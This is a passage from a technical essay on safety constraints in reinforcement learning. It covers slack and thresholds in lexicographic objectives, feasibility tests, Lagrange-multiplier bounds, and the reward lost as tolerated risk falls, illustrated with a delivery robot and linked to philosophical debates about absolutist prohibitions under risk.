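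With *slack*, the designer sets how much less safe a policy may be than the safest one available. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use travel time to show how this differs from a threshold. "In 30 minutes" is a threshold, and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is a slack. In the guarded-store example, a slack of 0.00001 is enough to let the robot stand still instead, and a slack of 0.00091 lets it take the long route.

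With slack, some policy still always qualifies, but the risk permitted depends on the environment. If the safest policy fails on 30% of runs, a slack of 0.001 permits failure on 30.1%. The slack also has to exceed the estimation error, or chance differences can decide the outcome. After 10,000 trials on each of the two roads, two standard errors of the difference are about 0.0009, nearly as much as the collision probability itself. With that much slack, the robot could easily accept a road almost twice as dangerous as the other.

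### How slack accumulates over a run

Most learning algorithms that estimate action values rely on the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The method works because the agent really will take the maximising action when it reaches $s'$. A strict lexicographic version can learn one such function for safety and one for reward, and choose by reward among the safest actions.

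Skalse and colleagues use a small slack $\tau$, so that actions with nearly equal safety values count as tied. They prove that the method finds a lexicographically optimal policy if $\tau$ is smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions in any state. They note that a designer generally cannot determine this bound in advance. Taken literally, the condition excludes exact ties, where the gap is zero and reward should decide, so they presumably mean it to cover only actions with different values.

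For larger $\tau$, they prove that the loss in the safety objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run. With $\gamma=0.99$, a slack of 0.001 per action could reduce the safety objective by up to 0.1 over the run. The total loss can exceed the slack for one action because each estimate assumes the safest behaviour from the next step on, but the agent uses the slack again at that step.

Thresholds have the same difficulty. Tercan and Prabhu trace thresholded Q-learning to 1998 work by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, which Skalse and colleagues note did not include a convergence proof. Tercan and Prabhu show how the method fails in a small maze. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal worth 1, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct path takes two steps but crosses a bad tile, while a detour around the bad tiles takes four.

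With $\gamma=0.99$, the first step of the detour has a value of $0.99^3\approx 0.970$ for the first objective, so the threshold must be no higher than that. But when the agent is next to the goal, bumping into the wall has a value of 0.99, because the estimate assumes the agent will enter the goal on the next step. Bumping into the wall is therefore acceptable, and it touches no bad tile. The agent can do this at every step and never reach the goal.

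Slack does not solve the problem. The agent enters the goal only if the slack is below $1-\gamma=0.01$, and it can take the detour only if the slack is at least $\gamma(1-\gamma^2)\approx0.0197$. A slack value can meet both conditions only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, far lower than designers normally use.

Another failure occurs when the first objective accumulates over time. For example, a driver may want the most enjoyable trip that keeps total road tolls within a fixed allowance. Tercan and Prabhu solve this example by including the remaining money in the state, as is done for a chance constraint on total cost.

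They also propose adjusting the policy directly, so the agent does not need to learn an optimal value function. Their algorithm improves the most important objective until it reaches its threshold, then improves the next one using only changes that should not undo the first. In a maze with a path objective, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In a maze where the first objective was to reach the goal, 4 of 10 did. The mazes are small, so these results show that the approach can work but not that it is reliable.

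### Safety first, within a budget

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to learning from recorded data, where the agent cannot try anything new. Each update first changes the policy to lower its expected cost, then changes it to raise reward, with a penalty on cost that grows when the estimated cost exceeds a budget $d$. The policy has to stay close to the behaviour in the data throughout.

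Any policy with an expected cost of at most $d$ is eligible in the second stage, so the optimal policy is that of a CMDP with the same data requirement. The ordering is therefore not strict, despite the name. The first stage can help training find a policy within the budget, but it does not make the safest policy the target.

The researchers compared LexiSafe with five other methods on 12 simulated robot tasks. LexiSafe stayed within budget on every task, as did two of the others: FISOR, which uses hard constraints, and LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and performance. The table gives average rewards on a normalised scale and average costs as a fraction of the budget.

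| Method | Reward, Safety Gymnasium (5 tasks) | Cost | Reward, Bullet Safety Gym (7 tasks) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

LexiSafe did best under a cost budget because it earned the highest average reward and using more of the budget is allowed. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe FISOR's policies as often overly conservative. But FISOR had a lower cost than LexiSafe on all 12 tasks, so it would rank higher on each of them in a strict lexicographic comparison.

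A second version of LexiSafe handles several costs in order of importance, each with its own budget. In a driving simulator, it first reduced crashes, then speeding, and then increased reward while keeping both costs within budget. A method that subtracted a weighted sum of the costs from the reward did not reliably stay within the budgets, even with a weight of 5,000 on crashes. The comparison does not show that the ordering caused the difference, because LexiSafe also adjusted its penalties during training while the other method kept its weights fixed.

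## Checking that some policy can meet the constraint

If a policy is still over its limit after a long training run, the algorithm may need more time, or the limit may be impossible to meet. Training results alone rarely show which is true. Before training, a designer who knows the model can ignore the reward, find the safest policy, and check whether it meets the limit.

### The minimum-risk test

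The designer first ignores reward and finds the policy with the lowest violation probability, $p^*=\min_\pi p(\pi)$. If $p^*$ exceeds the tolerance $\delta$, no policy satisfies the chance constraint. Otherwise, the policy found satisfies it, and training for reward can begin.

For a task of fixed length $T$, this calculation is easier than the constrained problem. Let $u_t(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of a violation from time $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. At time $T$ it is 0 for every safe state, and before that the safe states satisfy

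$$u_t(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,u_{t+1}(s').$$

The average of $u_0$ over the starting states is $p^*$. We can work backwards because the steps do not share a budget. The safest policy never needs to randomize, since a mixture of policies cannot be safer than the safest one in it. Schmid and colleagues give this calculation as the way to check that their joint chance constraint is feasible.

Suppose again that a parked robot has a collision probability of 0.0001, but no guarded store is available. Standing still is then the safest option, so $p^*=0.0001$, and no policy meets a tolerance of $\delta=0.00005$.

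For an expected-cost budget, the designer minimises expected cost instead, and for a CVaR limit, the designer minimises CVaR. Several budgets have to be checked together, because one policy must meet all of them. Suppose the robot must deliver, and the long route uses 3 units of battery charge while the short route uses 1. The budgets are 0.012 for expected collision cost and 1.5 for expected charge. Each budget can be met on its own, the first by taking the long route and the second by taking the short route. But no policy meets both, because the collision budget allows the short route on at most 20% of runs and the charge budget requires it on at least 75%.

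*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) measures the margin in a feasible problem by finding the policy that does best on its worst constraint. When no policy meets every constraint, the same calculation shows how far the budgets are from being compatible. With each margin measured as a fraction of its budget, the robot does best by taking the short route on about 54% of runs, which exceeds both budgets by 28%.

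When the model is unknown, a policy trained to minimise risk shows that the constraint is feasible if its risk is low enough. If its risk is too high, the constraint may still be feasible, because training may have missed a better policy. Proving infeasibility requires a lower bound on risk that holds for every policy, which usually has to come from knowledge of the system itself.

### Why the lowest risk can be too high

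Noise sometimes sets a lower bound on every policy's probability of violating the constraint. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor, and one random Gaussian disturbance pushes it sideways before it can correct its course. If the robot is in the middle and each wall is 4 standard deviations away, it hits a wall with probability about 0.00006. The middle is the safest position, so no policy can meet a smaller tolerance. With the walls 5 standard deviations away, the probability falls to about 0.0000006, but a Gaussian disturbance has no maximum, so a tolerance of zero is infeasible in a corridor of any width.

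These figures depend on the far tail of the noise model, which few designers have the data to check. Student's *t*-distribution with five degrees of freedom has a bell shape similar to the normal distribution's but produces large disturbances more often. With the same standard deviation, the probability of hitting a wall 4 standard deviations away is about 0.0036, over fifty times higher than under the normal distribution. If the real disturbance can never exceed 3.9 standard deviations, the probability is zero. A claim of infeasibility based on unbounded noise therefore depends on the assumed tail being right.

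Bounded noise can also make a constraint infeasible. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) varied the probability that an agent in a small grid world moves in the direction it chose. When that probability was too low, no policy could meet the cost budget, so the linear programme had no solution.

From some starting states, no policy can avoid a violation, even though none has happened yet. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it starts 22 metres from an obstacle and cannot steer around it, it will crash. If one start in a thousand is like this, $p^*$ is at least 0.001.

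Other harms are outside the agent's control, such as the van hitting the parked robot. The designer could count only the collisions that the robot causes, which is a fair way to judge the robot. But excluding the other collisions does not prevent them, so someone else has to take responsibility for them.

Long tasks are another cause, because even a small unavoidable risk at each step accumulates, as it did over the robot's thousand trips. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, restate the requirement so that a system with no fixed end can meet it. They pick a random finishing time, with a probability $\gamma$ of continuing after each step, and limit the probability of failing by then. If every step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.0001 and $\gamma=0.99$, the agent survives to the finishing time with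 probability about 0.99, but its probability of surviving forever is zero. Restating the limit doesn't make the system safer, and the new limit gives little weight to late failures because only about 0.7% of runs last 500 steps.

Finally, the designer may have tested a safe approximation instead of the original requirement. For example, the expected-cost budget of 0.001 limited the robot to one delivery in ten. If the robot had to deliver on every run, no policy could meet that budget, but the long route would still meet the original probability limit. The minimum-risk test should therefore use the original requirement wherever possible.

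### Feasible now and feasible later

A policy can satisfy its constraint at one step and move into a state from which no policy can satisfy it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish two properties in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A state is *initially feasible* if some policy satisfies the controller's constraint from there, and *endlessly feasible* if such a policy will still exist at every later step. The two can differ because the controller's constraint usually covers only a limited number of future steps.

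When the car is 22 metres from the obstacle, a controller that plans one second ahead predicts no collision, because the car can travel only 20 metres in that time. The state is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible. A controller that plans three seconds ahead would have started braking earlier.

Yang and colleagues found this behaviour in a simulated emergency-braking task. A controller that planned five steps ahead approached too fast, then braked as hard as it could after a violation had become unavoidable. Planning further ahead solved the problem. A reinforcement-learning policy with 50 training steps also drove into a state it could not recover from. It stayed within the constraint throughout after 10,000 training steps, so the constraint was feasible and the earlier failure came from too little training.

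### Safety sets that depend on the remaining budget

With a cost budget, whether a state is feasible depends on how much of the budget is left. Brahmanage and Kumar make this precise. Let $V_c^*(s)$ be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q_c^*(s,a)$ the lowest achievable after taking action $a$ there. For a remaining budget $b$, the *budget-conditioned safety sets* are

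$$\mathcal{S}(b)=\{s:V_c^*(s)\le b\},\qquad \mathcal{A}(s,b)=\{a:Q_c^*(s,a)\le b\}.$$

The first contains the states from which some policy can stay within $b$ on average. The second contains the actions that keep this possible.

Every state in $\mathcal{S}(b)$ has at least one action in $\mathcal{A}(s,b)$, because $V_c^*(s)$ is the minimum of $Q_c^*(s,a)$ over actions, and the action that attains this minimum has $Q_c^*(s,a)=V_c^*(s)\le b$. An agent inside the set therefore always has an action that is safe in the sense that its expected future cost can stay within the budget, though the action may still lead to a collision.

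Keeping the agent inside the set is harder. The obvious method, subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs, can fail when transitions are random. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, its next state will bring a cost of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, an initial budget of 1 is just enough on average. But after an unlucky transition, the agent still has a budget of 1 and faces a cost of 2, so no action can keep it within budget.

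Brahmanage and Kumar update the budget by a different rule:

$$b'=V_c^*(s')+\frac{b-Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The first term gives the agent enough for the unavoidable cost from its new state, and the second carries forward whatever the previous action left unused. In the example, the new budget is 2 after bad luck and 0 after good luck. The second term is never negative for an action in $\mathcal{A}(s,b)$, so the new budget always covers $V_c^*(s')$ and the agent stays inside the set. The rule also balances on average. Since $Q_c^*(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_c^*(s')]$, it follows that

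$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b']=b,$$

and the expected total cost cannot exceed the initial budget. The guarantee requires that budget to be at least the average of $V_c^*$ over the starting states, which is the minimum-cost test again.

The method can lose reward because every permitted action must fit the budget by itself. For example, if the original robot, which can stand still without risk, has a budget of 0.015, the safety set excludes the short route because its expected cost is 0.02. The robot then always takes the long route and earns 6, while the best CMDP policy chooses randomly between the routes and earns 8. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their constraint may be stricter than the original one, but the loss of reward was small in their grid world.

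They also learn $V_c^*$ and $Q_c^*$ from recorded data, ignoring the reward, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the estimates are accurate. On three groups of benchmark tasks (38 tasks in all), the method's average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the budget.

### How much room the constraint leaves

Passing the test does not make a constraint easy to work with. Much of the theory also assumes *Slater's condition*, which says that some policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies the constraint with room to spare:

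$$J_c(\bar\pi)\le d-\xi\quad\text{for some }\xi>0.$$

The largest possible $\xi$ is the budget minus the lowest achievable cost. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, call this difference the Slater constant, $\zeta$.

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes Slater's condition as mild, because designers usually know of a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. This is less convincing for very strict limits. If costs cannot be negative, a budget of zero never satisfies the condition, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

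The condition matters partly because it limits the Lagrange multiplier, the price that training puts on each unit of cost. For any multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, the best achievable value of the penalised objective is at least what $\bar\pi$ achieves:

$$\max_\pi\big[J(\pi)+\lambda(d-J_c(\pi))\big]\ge J(\bar\pi)+\lambda\xi.$$

At the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, the left-hand side equals $J^*$, the highest reward that the constraint permits. Rearranging gives the bound that Ding and colleagues prove:

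$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

For the original robot with $d=0.015$, standing still leaves a slack of 0.015 and earns nothing, while the best permitted policy earns 8. The bound on the multiplier is therefore $8/0.015\approx533$, and its true value is 400.

The multiplier can become very large when a small reduction in risk requires giving up a lot of reward. The guarded store, for example, has a reward of −100 and a collision probability of 0.00009. Under a collision limit of 0.000095, the best policy uses the store half the time and stands still otherwise, earning −50. The store's collision probability is only 0.000005 below the limit, so the bound on the multiplier is $50/0.000005$, or 10 million, which is also the multiplier's true value.

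An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier during training can use such a bound as a ceiling. If no policy is feasible, no ceiling is high enough, because every policy exceeds the limit and the algorithm keeps raising the multiplier. Recovery steps, which reduce cost alone for a while, don't help either, because they can't bring a policy's cost below the lowest achievable cost.

### Why learning gets harder as the room shrinks

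Vaswani and colleagues asked how many samples an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy if it can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a permitted reward shortfall of $\varepsilon$, the numbers are, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

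The first figure applies if the policy may exceed the cost limit by up to $\varepsilon$, and is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The second applies if the policy must stay within the limit. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better than the second figure in the worst case.

The factor $1/\zeta^2$ comes from the multiplier. The algorithm uses a slightly stricter limit so that its policy meets the true one despite estimation error. Each unit of extra strictness lowers the reward by about $\lambda^*$, which can be as large as a constant divided by $\zeta$. To keep the loss in reward below $\varepsilon$, the algorithm can tighten the limit only by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\zeta$. The estimation error must therefore be about that small, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

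For the robot whose lowest possible collision probability is 0.0001, changing the tolerance from 0.0002 to 0.00011 reduces the room from 0.0001 to 0.00001, which increases the second formula a hundredfold. Allowing small violations helps little at such tolerances. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the robot could collide on more than 1% of runs when its owner asked for about one in ten thousand. A useful $\varepsilon$ would have to be smaller than the tolerance, which makes the first formula large too.

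Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, obtain the same $1/\zeta^2$ penalty when reward and cost are long-run averages. The designer may also have to estimate the room. Vaswani and colleagues can estimate it to within a factor of two, with a number of queries that also grows as $1/\zeta^2$. For an agent that learns by acting rather than from a simulator, *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves an upper bound on the number of episodes that grows as the inverse fourth power of the room, so halving the room multiplies the bound by 16.

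Such conditions can be far too demanding in practice. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) bases its analysis on whether the margin is at least $T^{-1/8}H\sqrt{112m}$, for $T$ episodes of length $H$ and $m$ constraints. With one constraint and a margin of $0.1H$, meeting that condition takes about $1.6\times10^{16}$ episodes. The condition is part of a proof and does not measure how long learning takes, but it gives a designer with a tight limit very little assurance.

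### What to do when no policy qualifies

One response is to return no policy. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build this option into the learning algorithm. Like HC-RLHF, the language-model method described earlier, the algorithm tests a candidate on reserved data and returns "No Solution Found" if the test does not give enough confidence that the candidate is safe. This output does not prove that the constraint is infeasible, because the same candidate might have passed with more data.

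In their diabetes example, the policy calculates insulin doses for a simulated patient. The algorithm keeps the initial policy until the data show with enough confidence that a new one will not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. It found improvements from one to five months of data, and in 200 trials never made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, although its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The constraint is always feasible because the initial policy meets it: low blood sugar only has to be no more common than under that policy.

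Refusing to return a policy works well if there is an acceptable fallback, such as an existing treatment. It doesn't help a car that is already moving towards an obstacle. Even the delivery robot, which stands still without a policy, then has a collision probability of 0.0001, twice the tolerance of 0.00005. The owner does at least learn from the refusal that the requirement cannot be met.

When the system has to act, the least-violating policy is the natural choice, but "least-violating" needs a careful definition. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to increase reward in states from which it can avoid all future violations, and to reduce violations in the others. The method scores every violation at 25, whatever its size, so the agent may learn to make a crash later or less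 likely but has no incentive to make it gentler. An owner who cares about severity should keep the size of the cost in the score.

Like a lexicographic ranking, this response always produces a policy, no matter how dangerous that policy is, so the designer should report the policy's probability of violating the constraint next to the original tolerance.

The owner can instead raise the tolerance openly, leaving a record of who accepted the extra risk and why. The minimum-risk test gives the smallest value that would work, which is 0.0001 for the robot. At that value the robot can only stand still, but at 0.0002 it can take the long route on one run in nine. Raising the tolerance is reasonable if the original figure was a guess, but not if it came from a legal limit or from what the people at risk had agreed to. If the owner raises it every time no policy can meet it, the tolerance no longer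 limits risk.

The remaining option is to change the task by adding a safer action, shortening the run, lowering the speed or excluding starting states from which failure is certain. These changes can be expensive, and some make the system less useful. But they reduce the risk itself, so they are the best response when the harm is severe and the tolerance is well justified. For example, moving the corridor walls from 4 to 5 standard deviations away makes the lowest achievable collision probability about 110 times smaller. The designer can then rerun the test with the original tolerance.

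## What optimal policies do as tolerated risk approaches zero

Suppose that the designer knows the model and can solve the problem exactly, so that poor training cannot explain what the robot does.

### Where the constraints coincide

A budget, a chance constraint and a CVaR limit can disagree about which of two routes is safer. They stop disagreeing when the permitted cost is zero. Let $Z\ge0$ be the total cost of a run, and count any positive cost as a violation. The average over the worst runs is at least the average over all runs, and setting $\nu=0$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives an upper bound:

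$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\alpha}.$$

The expected cost is zero exactly when CVaR is zero. If the expected cost is zero, Markov's inequality gives $\Pr(Z\ge z)=0$ for every positive $z$, so $\Pr(Z>0)=0$. Conversely, a cost that is zero with probability 1 has an expected value of zero. At zero tolerance, all three constraints therefore permit the same policies, those that incur a cost with probability zero, and this requirement is called an *almost-sure constraint*. The tail fraction $\alpha$ no longer matters, and neither does the discount factor, since a discounted positive cost is still positive.

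Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) rely on this equivalence in *SB-TRPO*. They require that the agent almost surely never visits an unsafe state, then replace that requirement with an expected cost of zero so that they can use existing CMDP methods. This replacement works only if costs are never negative. In Safe RLHF, where a harmless response has a negative cost, an average cost of zero still allows harmful responses.

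A chance constraint with $\delta=0$ rules out all cost only if the cost limit $d$ is also zero. With $d=1$, it still permits the short route, where no collision costs more than 1, so the robot earns 10. An expected-cost budget of zero makes the robot stay still.

If some policy has no risk, the policies that a lexicographic objective ranks as safest are exactly those that satisfy the almost-sure constraint, so maximizing reward among them gives the same optimal policies in both formulations. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. The agent goes around the region under a zero threshold or a lexicographic objective, but can cut through its edge under a positive threshold or a penalty.

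If every policy has some risk, only the lexicographic objective still selects a policy, and the choice of safety measure matters again. A robot that must deliver takes the long route if its first priority is to minimise collision probability or expected cost, but the short route if its first priority is to minimise CVaR at $\alpha=0.001$. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a finite MDP, an idealised form of their training update converges to the lowest achievable expected cost and then to the highest reward at that cost. Their method therefore seeks a lexicographic optimum, which solves their stated constrained problem only when a zero-cost policy exists.

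### The reward lost as the tolerance falls

Let $V(\delta)$ be the highest average reward that the delivery robot can earn when its collision probability is at most $\delta$.

| Tolerance $\delta$ | Best policy | Average reward $V(\delta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Short route every time | 10 |
| 0.01 | Short route on 47% of runs, long route on the rest | 7.9 |
| 0.001 | Long route every time | 6 |
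| 0.0001 | Long route on 10% of runs, otherwise stand still | 0.6 |
| 0 | Stand still | 0 |

These values are a piecewise linear function of $\delta$. The function rises at 6,000 units of reward per unit of probability up to $\delta=0.001$, then at about 211 up to $\delta=0.02$, and is flat beyond that. Cutting the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.001 makes the robot twenty times safer and reduces its reward by 40%. Cutting it tenfold again, to 0.0001, reduces the remaining reward by 90%.

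The curve is concave (it never gets steeper as $\delta$ increases) because the robot can randomise. Take the best policies for two tolerances, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and toss a coin at the start of the run that selects the first with probability $\theta$. The collision probability of the mixture is at most $\theta\delta_1+(1-\theta)\delta_2$, and its reward is $\theta V(\delta_1)+(1-\theta)V(\delta_2)$. The best policy at that intermediate tolerance must do at least as well, so

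$$V\big(\theta\delta_1+(1-\theta)\delta_2\big)\ge\theta V(\delta_1)+(1-\theta)V(\delta_2).$$

Without randomisation, the curve is a staircase with jumps at 0.001 and 0.02.

This proof also works for an expected-cost budget, but it fails for CVaR, where a mixture can be riskier than either policy in it. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a CVaR limit of 1, the robot can take the short route every time and earn 10. If the limit is tightened by 1%, to 0.99, the best it can do is take the long route on 99% of runs, which reduces its reward by 41%, to 5.94.

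For the chance constraint, the slope of the curve is the Lagrange multiplier. If $\delta$ is above the lowest achievable risk, the optimal multiplier $\lambda$ satisfies

$$V(\delta)=\max_\pi\big[J(\pi)+\lambda(\delta-p(\pi))\big],$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the collision probability. Now consider another tolerance $\delta'$ and its best policy $\pi'$. That policy cannot beat the maximum, so $V(\delta')+\lambda(\delta-p(\pi'))\le V(\delta)$. Since $p(\pi')\le\delta'$,

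$$V(\delta')\le V(\delta)+\lambda(\delta'-\delta).$$

A straight line of slope $\lambda$ through the curve's point at $\delta$ therefore never falls below the curve. Where the curve has no corner, only the tangent has this property, so $\lambda$ equals the curve's slope. At the corner at $\delta=0.001$, any multiplier $\lambda$ between 211 and 6,000 gives such a line.

The optimal reward is a concave function of the tolerated risk, so its slope is steepest near zero. As the tolerance falls, the planner first gives up the risks that bring the least reward per unit of risk, so the last reductions lose the most reward per unit.

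With finitely many states and actions, the slope of $V$ at zero is finite, but a continuous choice can make it infinite. Suppose the robot has one road and a speed control. At speed $v$, between 0 and 1, it earns $10v$ and collides with probability $0.02v^2$. Then $V(\delta)=10\sqrt{\delta/0.02}$. The multiplier is 250 at $\delta=0.02$, 2,500 at 0.0002 and 25,000 at 0.000002. It grows without bound as $\delta$ approaches zero, so no finite penalty makes this robot stop completely.

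The robot's reward at zero tolerated risk is the best reward available without risk, so a steep slope near zero does not by itself mean that the robot will achieve nothing at zero. If the robot had a fenced path with no collision risk and a reward of 5.9, the curve would start at 5.9 instead of 0, and banning all risk would reduce the reward very little compared with a tolerance of 0.001.

### Acting on a small fraction of occasions

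At $\delta=0.0001$ the robot drives on one run in ten, and its collision probability on that run is 0.001, ten times the limit. At $\delta=0.000001$ it would drive on one run in a thousand. Tightening the limit reduces the number of deliveries but doesn't make the driving safer, so there is still an average of one collision per thousand deliveries.

Rationing trips this way may be what the designer meant if the limit exists to hold down total harm. A fleet that makes 100,000 runs a year at $\delta=0.0001$ can expect at most ten collisions. But rationing doesn't reduce the danger to a pedestrian who steps in front of a moving robot. If the designer meant that no trip should begin unless its own risk is at most 0.0001, the limit has to apply after the coin toss. The robot then stands still at every tolerance below 0.001, and the owner can see that no available route is safe enough.

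An average over runs is also easy to dilute. An owner who wants 1,000 deliveries a week can schedule 10,000 runs and have the robot stand still on 9,000 of them. The collision probability per run falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, but the numbers of deliveries and collisions stay the same. Counting collisions per delivery prevents this.

The robot with the speed control gains nothing from randomizing. At $\delta=0.0002$ it earns 1 by driving at a tenth of full speed on every run, while driving at full speed on one run in a hundred would earn only 0.1. Its risk per trip falls with the limit. Rationing therefore suggests that the robot has no option between standing still and a route that is too dangerous to take every time. A designer who dislikes rationing should look for an intermediate option before changing the constraint.

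### When every act carries some risk

Wagner and colleagues reject positive limits for catastrophic harm. They argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in truly safety-critical uses, and that people who set a positive threshold mistake a requirement for a tunable setting. The delivery robot shows a possible problem with this position. A ban on all risk forbids every useful act if each one carries some risk of a violation, and it leaves no permitted option if standing still is risky too.

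Moral philosophers have argued about the same difficulty for decades. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, traces it to Robert Nozick's 1974 work. It affects *absolutist* theories, which prohibit some kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, whatever the benefits. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked what such a theory should require of someone who does not know whether an act is of the prohibited kind.

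Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects to three ways a theory could treat acts that might violate a prohibition. The theory could forbid all such acts, but on anyone's evidence almost every act might be a violation. For example, any act could break a promise the agent has forgotten making. The theory could forbid only acts that are certain to be violations, but then the prohibition would hardly ever apply. Or it could forbid acts whose probability of being a violation exceeds some threshold between 0 and 1, but this leads to a problem with combinations of acts.

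How much of this applies to an MDP depends on where the probabilities come from. Huemer uses probabilities based on a person's evidence, which are rarely exactly zero. In an MDP, the designer sets the probabilities, and in a small grid world many of them can be exactly zero. An optimal policy under a zero risk limit can then be active and useful. But a designer who enters 0 for an event with a real probability of one in a billion ignores that risk, perhaps without noticing.

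Some philosophers defend ignoring sufficiently small risks, which they call *de minimis* risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, examines a weakness of such cut-offs, which is that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The long route's collision probability of 0.001 might consist of a thousand different kinds of accident, each with a probability of one in a million. If the designer ignores anything below one in a hundred thousand, the long route has zero risk in the model, and a zero limit permits it on every run. The cut-off should therefore apply to the total probability of a violation, which makes it a chance constraint with a small $\delta$.

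Giving a violation an infinitely negative value does not help either, because any positive probability of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (a different Smith from Jackson's co-author), describes a patient who will die without treatment and three drugs that all cure the disease but cause a fatal reaction with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. All three drugs have the same infinite expected loss, so the calculation permits any of them. Smith's framework instead uses separate dimensions of value, as Lee-Stronach had proposed. The lexicographic objective has that form, and it correctly selects the third drug. An almost-sure constraint rules out all three drugs and also leaving the patient untreated.

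### Acts that are permitted singly and forbidden together

*Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney, 2018) retells the case that Smith and Jackson used against thresholds. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless the skier is shot. The moral theory in the case requires killing a deliberate attacker in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them by accident. Nobody knows whether either skier is acting deliberately.

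Suppose the threshold is 5%, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. The risk from each shot alone is below the threshold, so the theory requires each shot. But the chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is $1-0.96^2=7.84\%$, so the theory also forbids shooting both.

In constraint terms, the theory applies a per-step limit to each shot and a joint limit to the pair. The robot can face the same conflict. With a tolerance of 0.001, the long route is acceptable on each of two trips, but taking it on both gives a collision probability of 0.001999. The MDP contains no contradiction, because the designer has to choose one of the two limits. Under a joint limit, whether the robot may drive on the second trip depends on what it does on the first. The philosophical replies are largely arguments for one limit or the other, and each has a drawback that a designer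 would also face.

One reply is to adopt the joint limit and accept that acts share an allowance of risk. Huemer objects with the example of criminal trials. Suppose punishing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden above a risk of 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in 100,000, which seems more than careful enough. Across a million convictions near that threshold, the probability of punishing at least one innocent person is about 99.995%. The joint limit therefore forbids almost any court system for a large country.

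It is also unclear whose acts should share the allowance. If every jury's convictions count, the standard of proof has to rise as the country holds more trials. If each jury has its own allowance, one might need 95% confidence in guilt and another 99%, only because the second had already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence. A robot company could exploit separate allowances by splitting a thousand deliveries by the long route among a hundred robots, each of which would meet a 1% limit on collision risk over its working life. The probability of at least one collision would still be 63%.

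Tarsney prefers the per-step limit. On his view, which he calls Minimalism, the theory assesses each choice by itself, and any combination of permitted choices is permitted. He supports this by observing that absolutist theories do not trade one violation against another. For example, they forbid a person to tell a lie now even to avoid telling five later.

Deciding what counts as one choice is difficult. Smith and Jackson imagine a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that this is still two choices, because the marksman could have shot either skier alone. But if the only options are one bullet for both or no shot, firing is a single choice with a 7.84% risk, and the theory forbids it. Whether the marksman may fire that bullet therefore depends on whether separate shots were possible. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but thinks that every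 alternative open to an absolutist is at least as bad.

He argues for this with a chain of cases. In the first, one person takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. Next, a thousand people each do this separately. Then one person does it a thousand times, first over a lifetime, then all at once, and then with a single button. By this point the probability of killing at least one innocent person is about 99.996%. In the last cases, the button is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people, and the person pressing it knows their names. An absolutist who permits the first case and forbids the last must object to an intermediate step that looks trivial.

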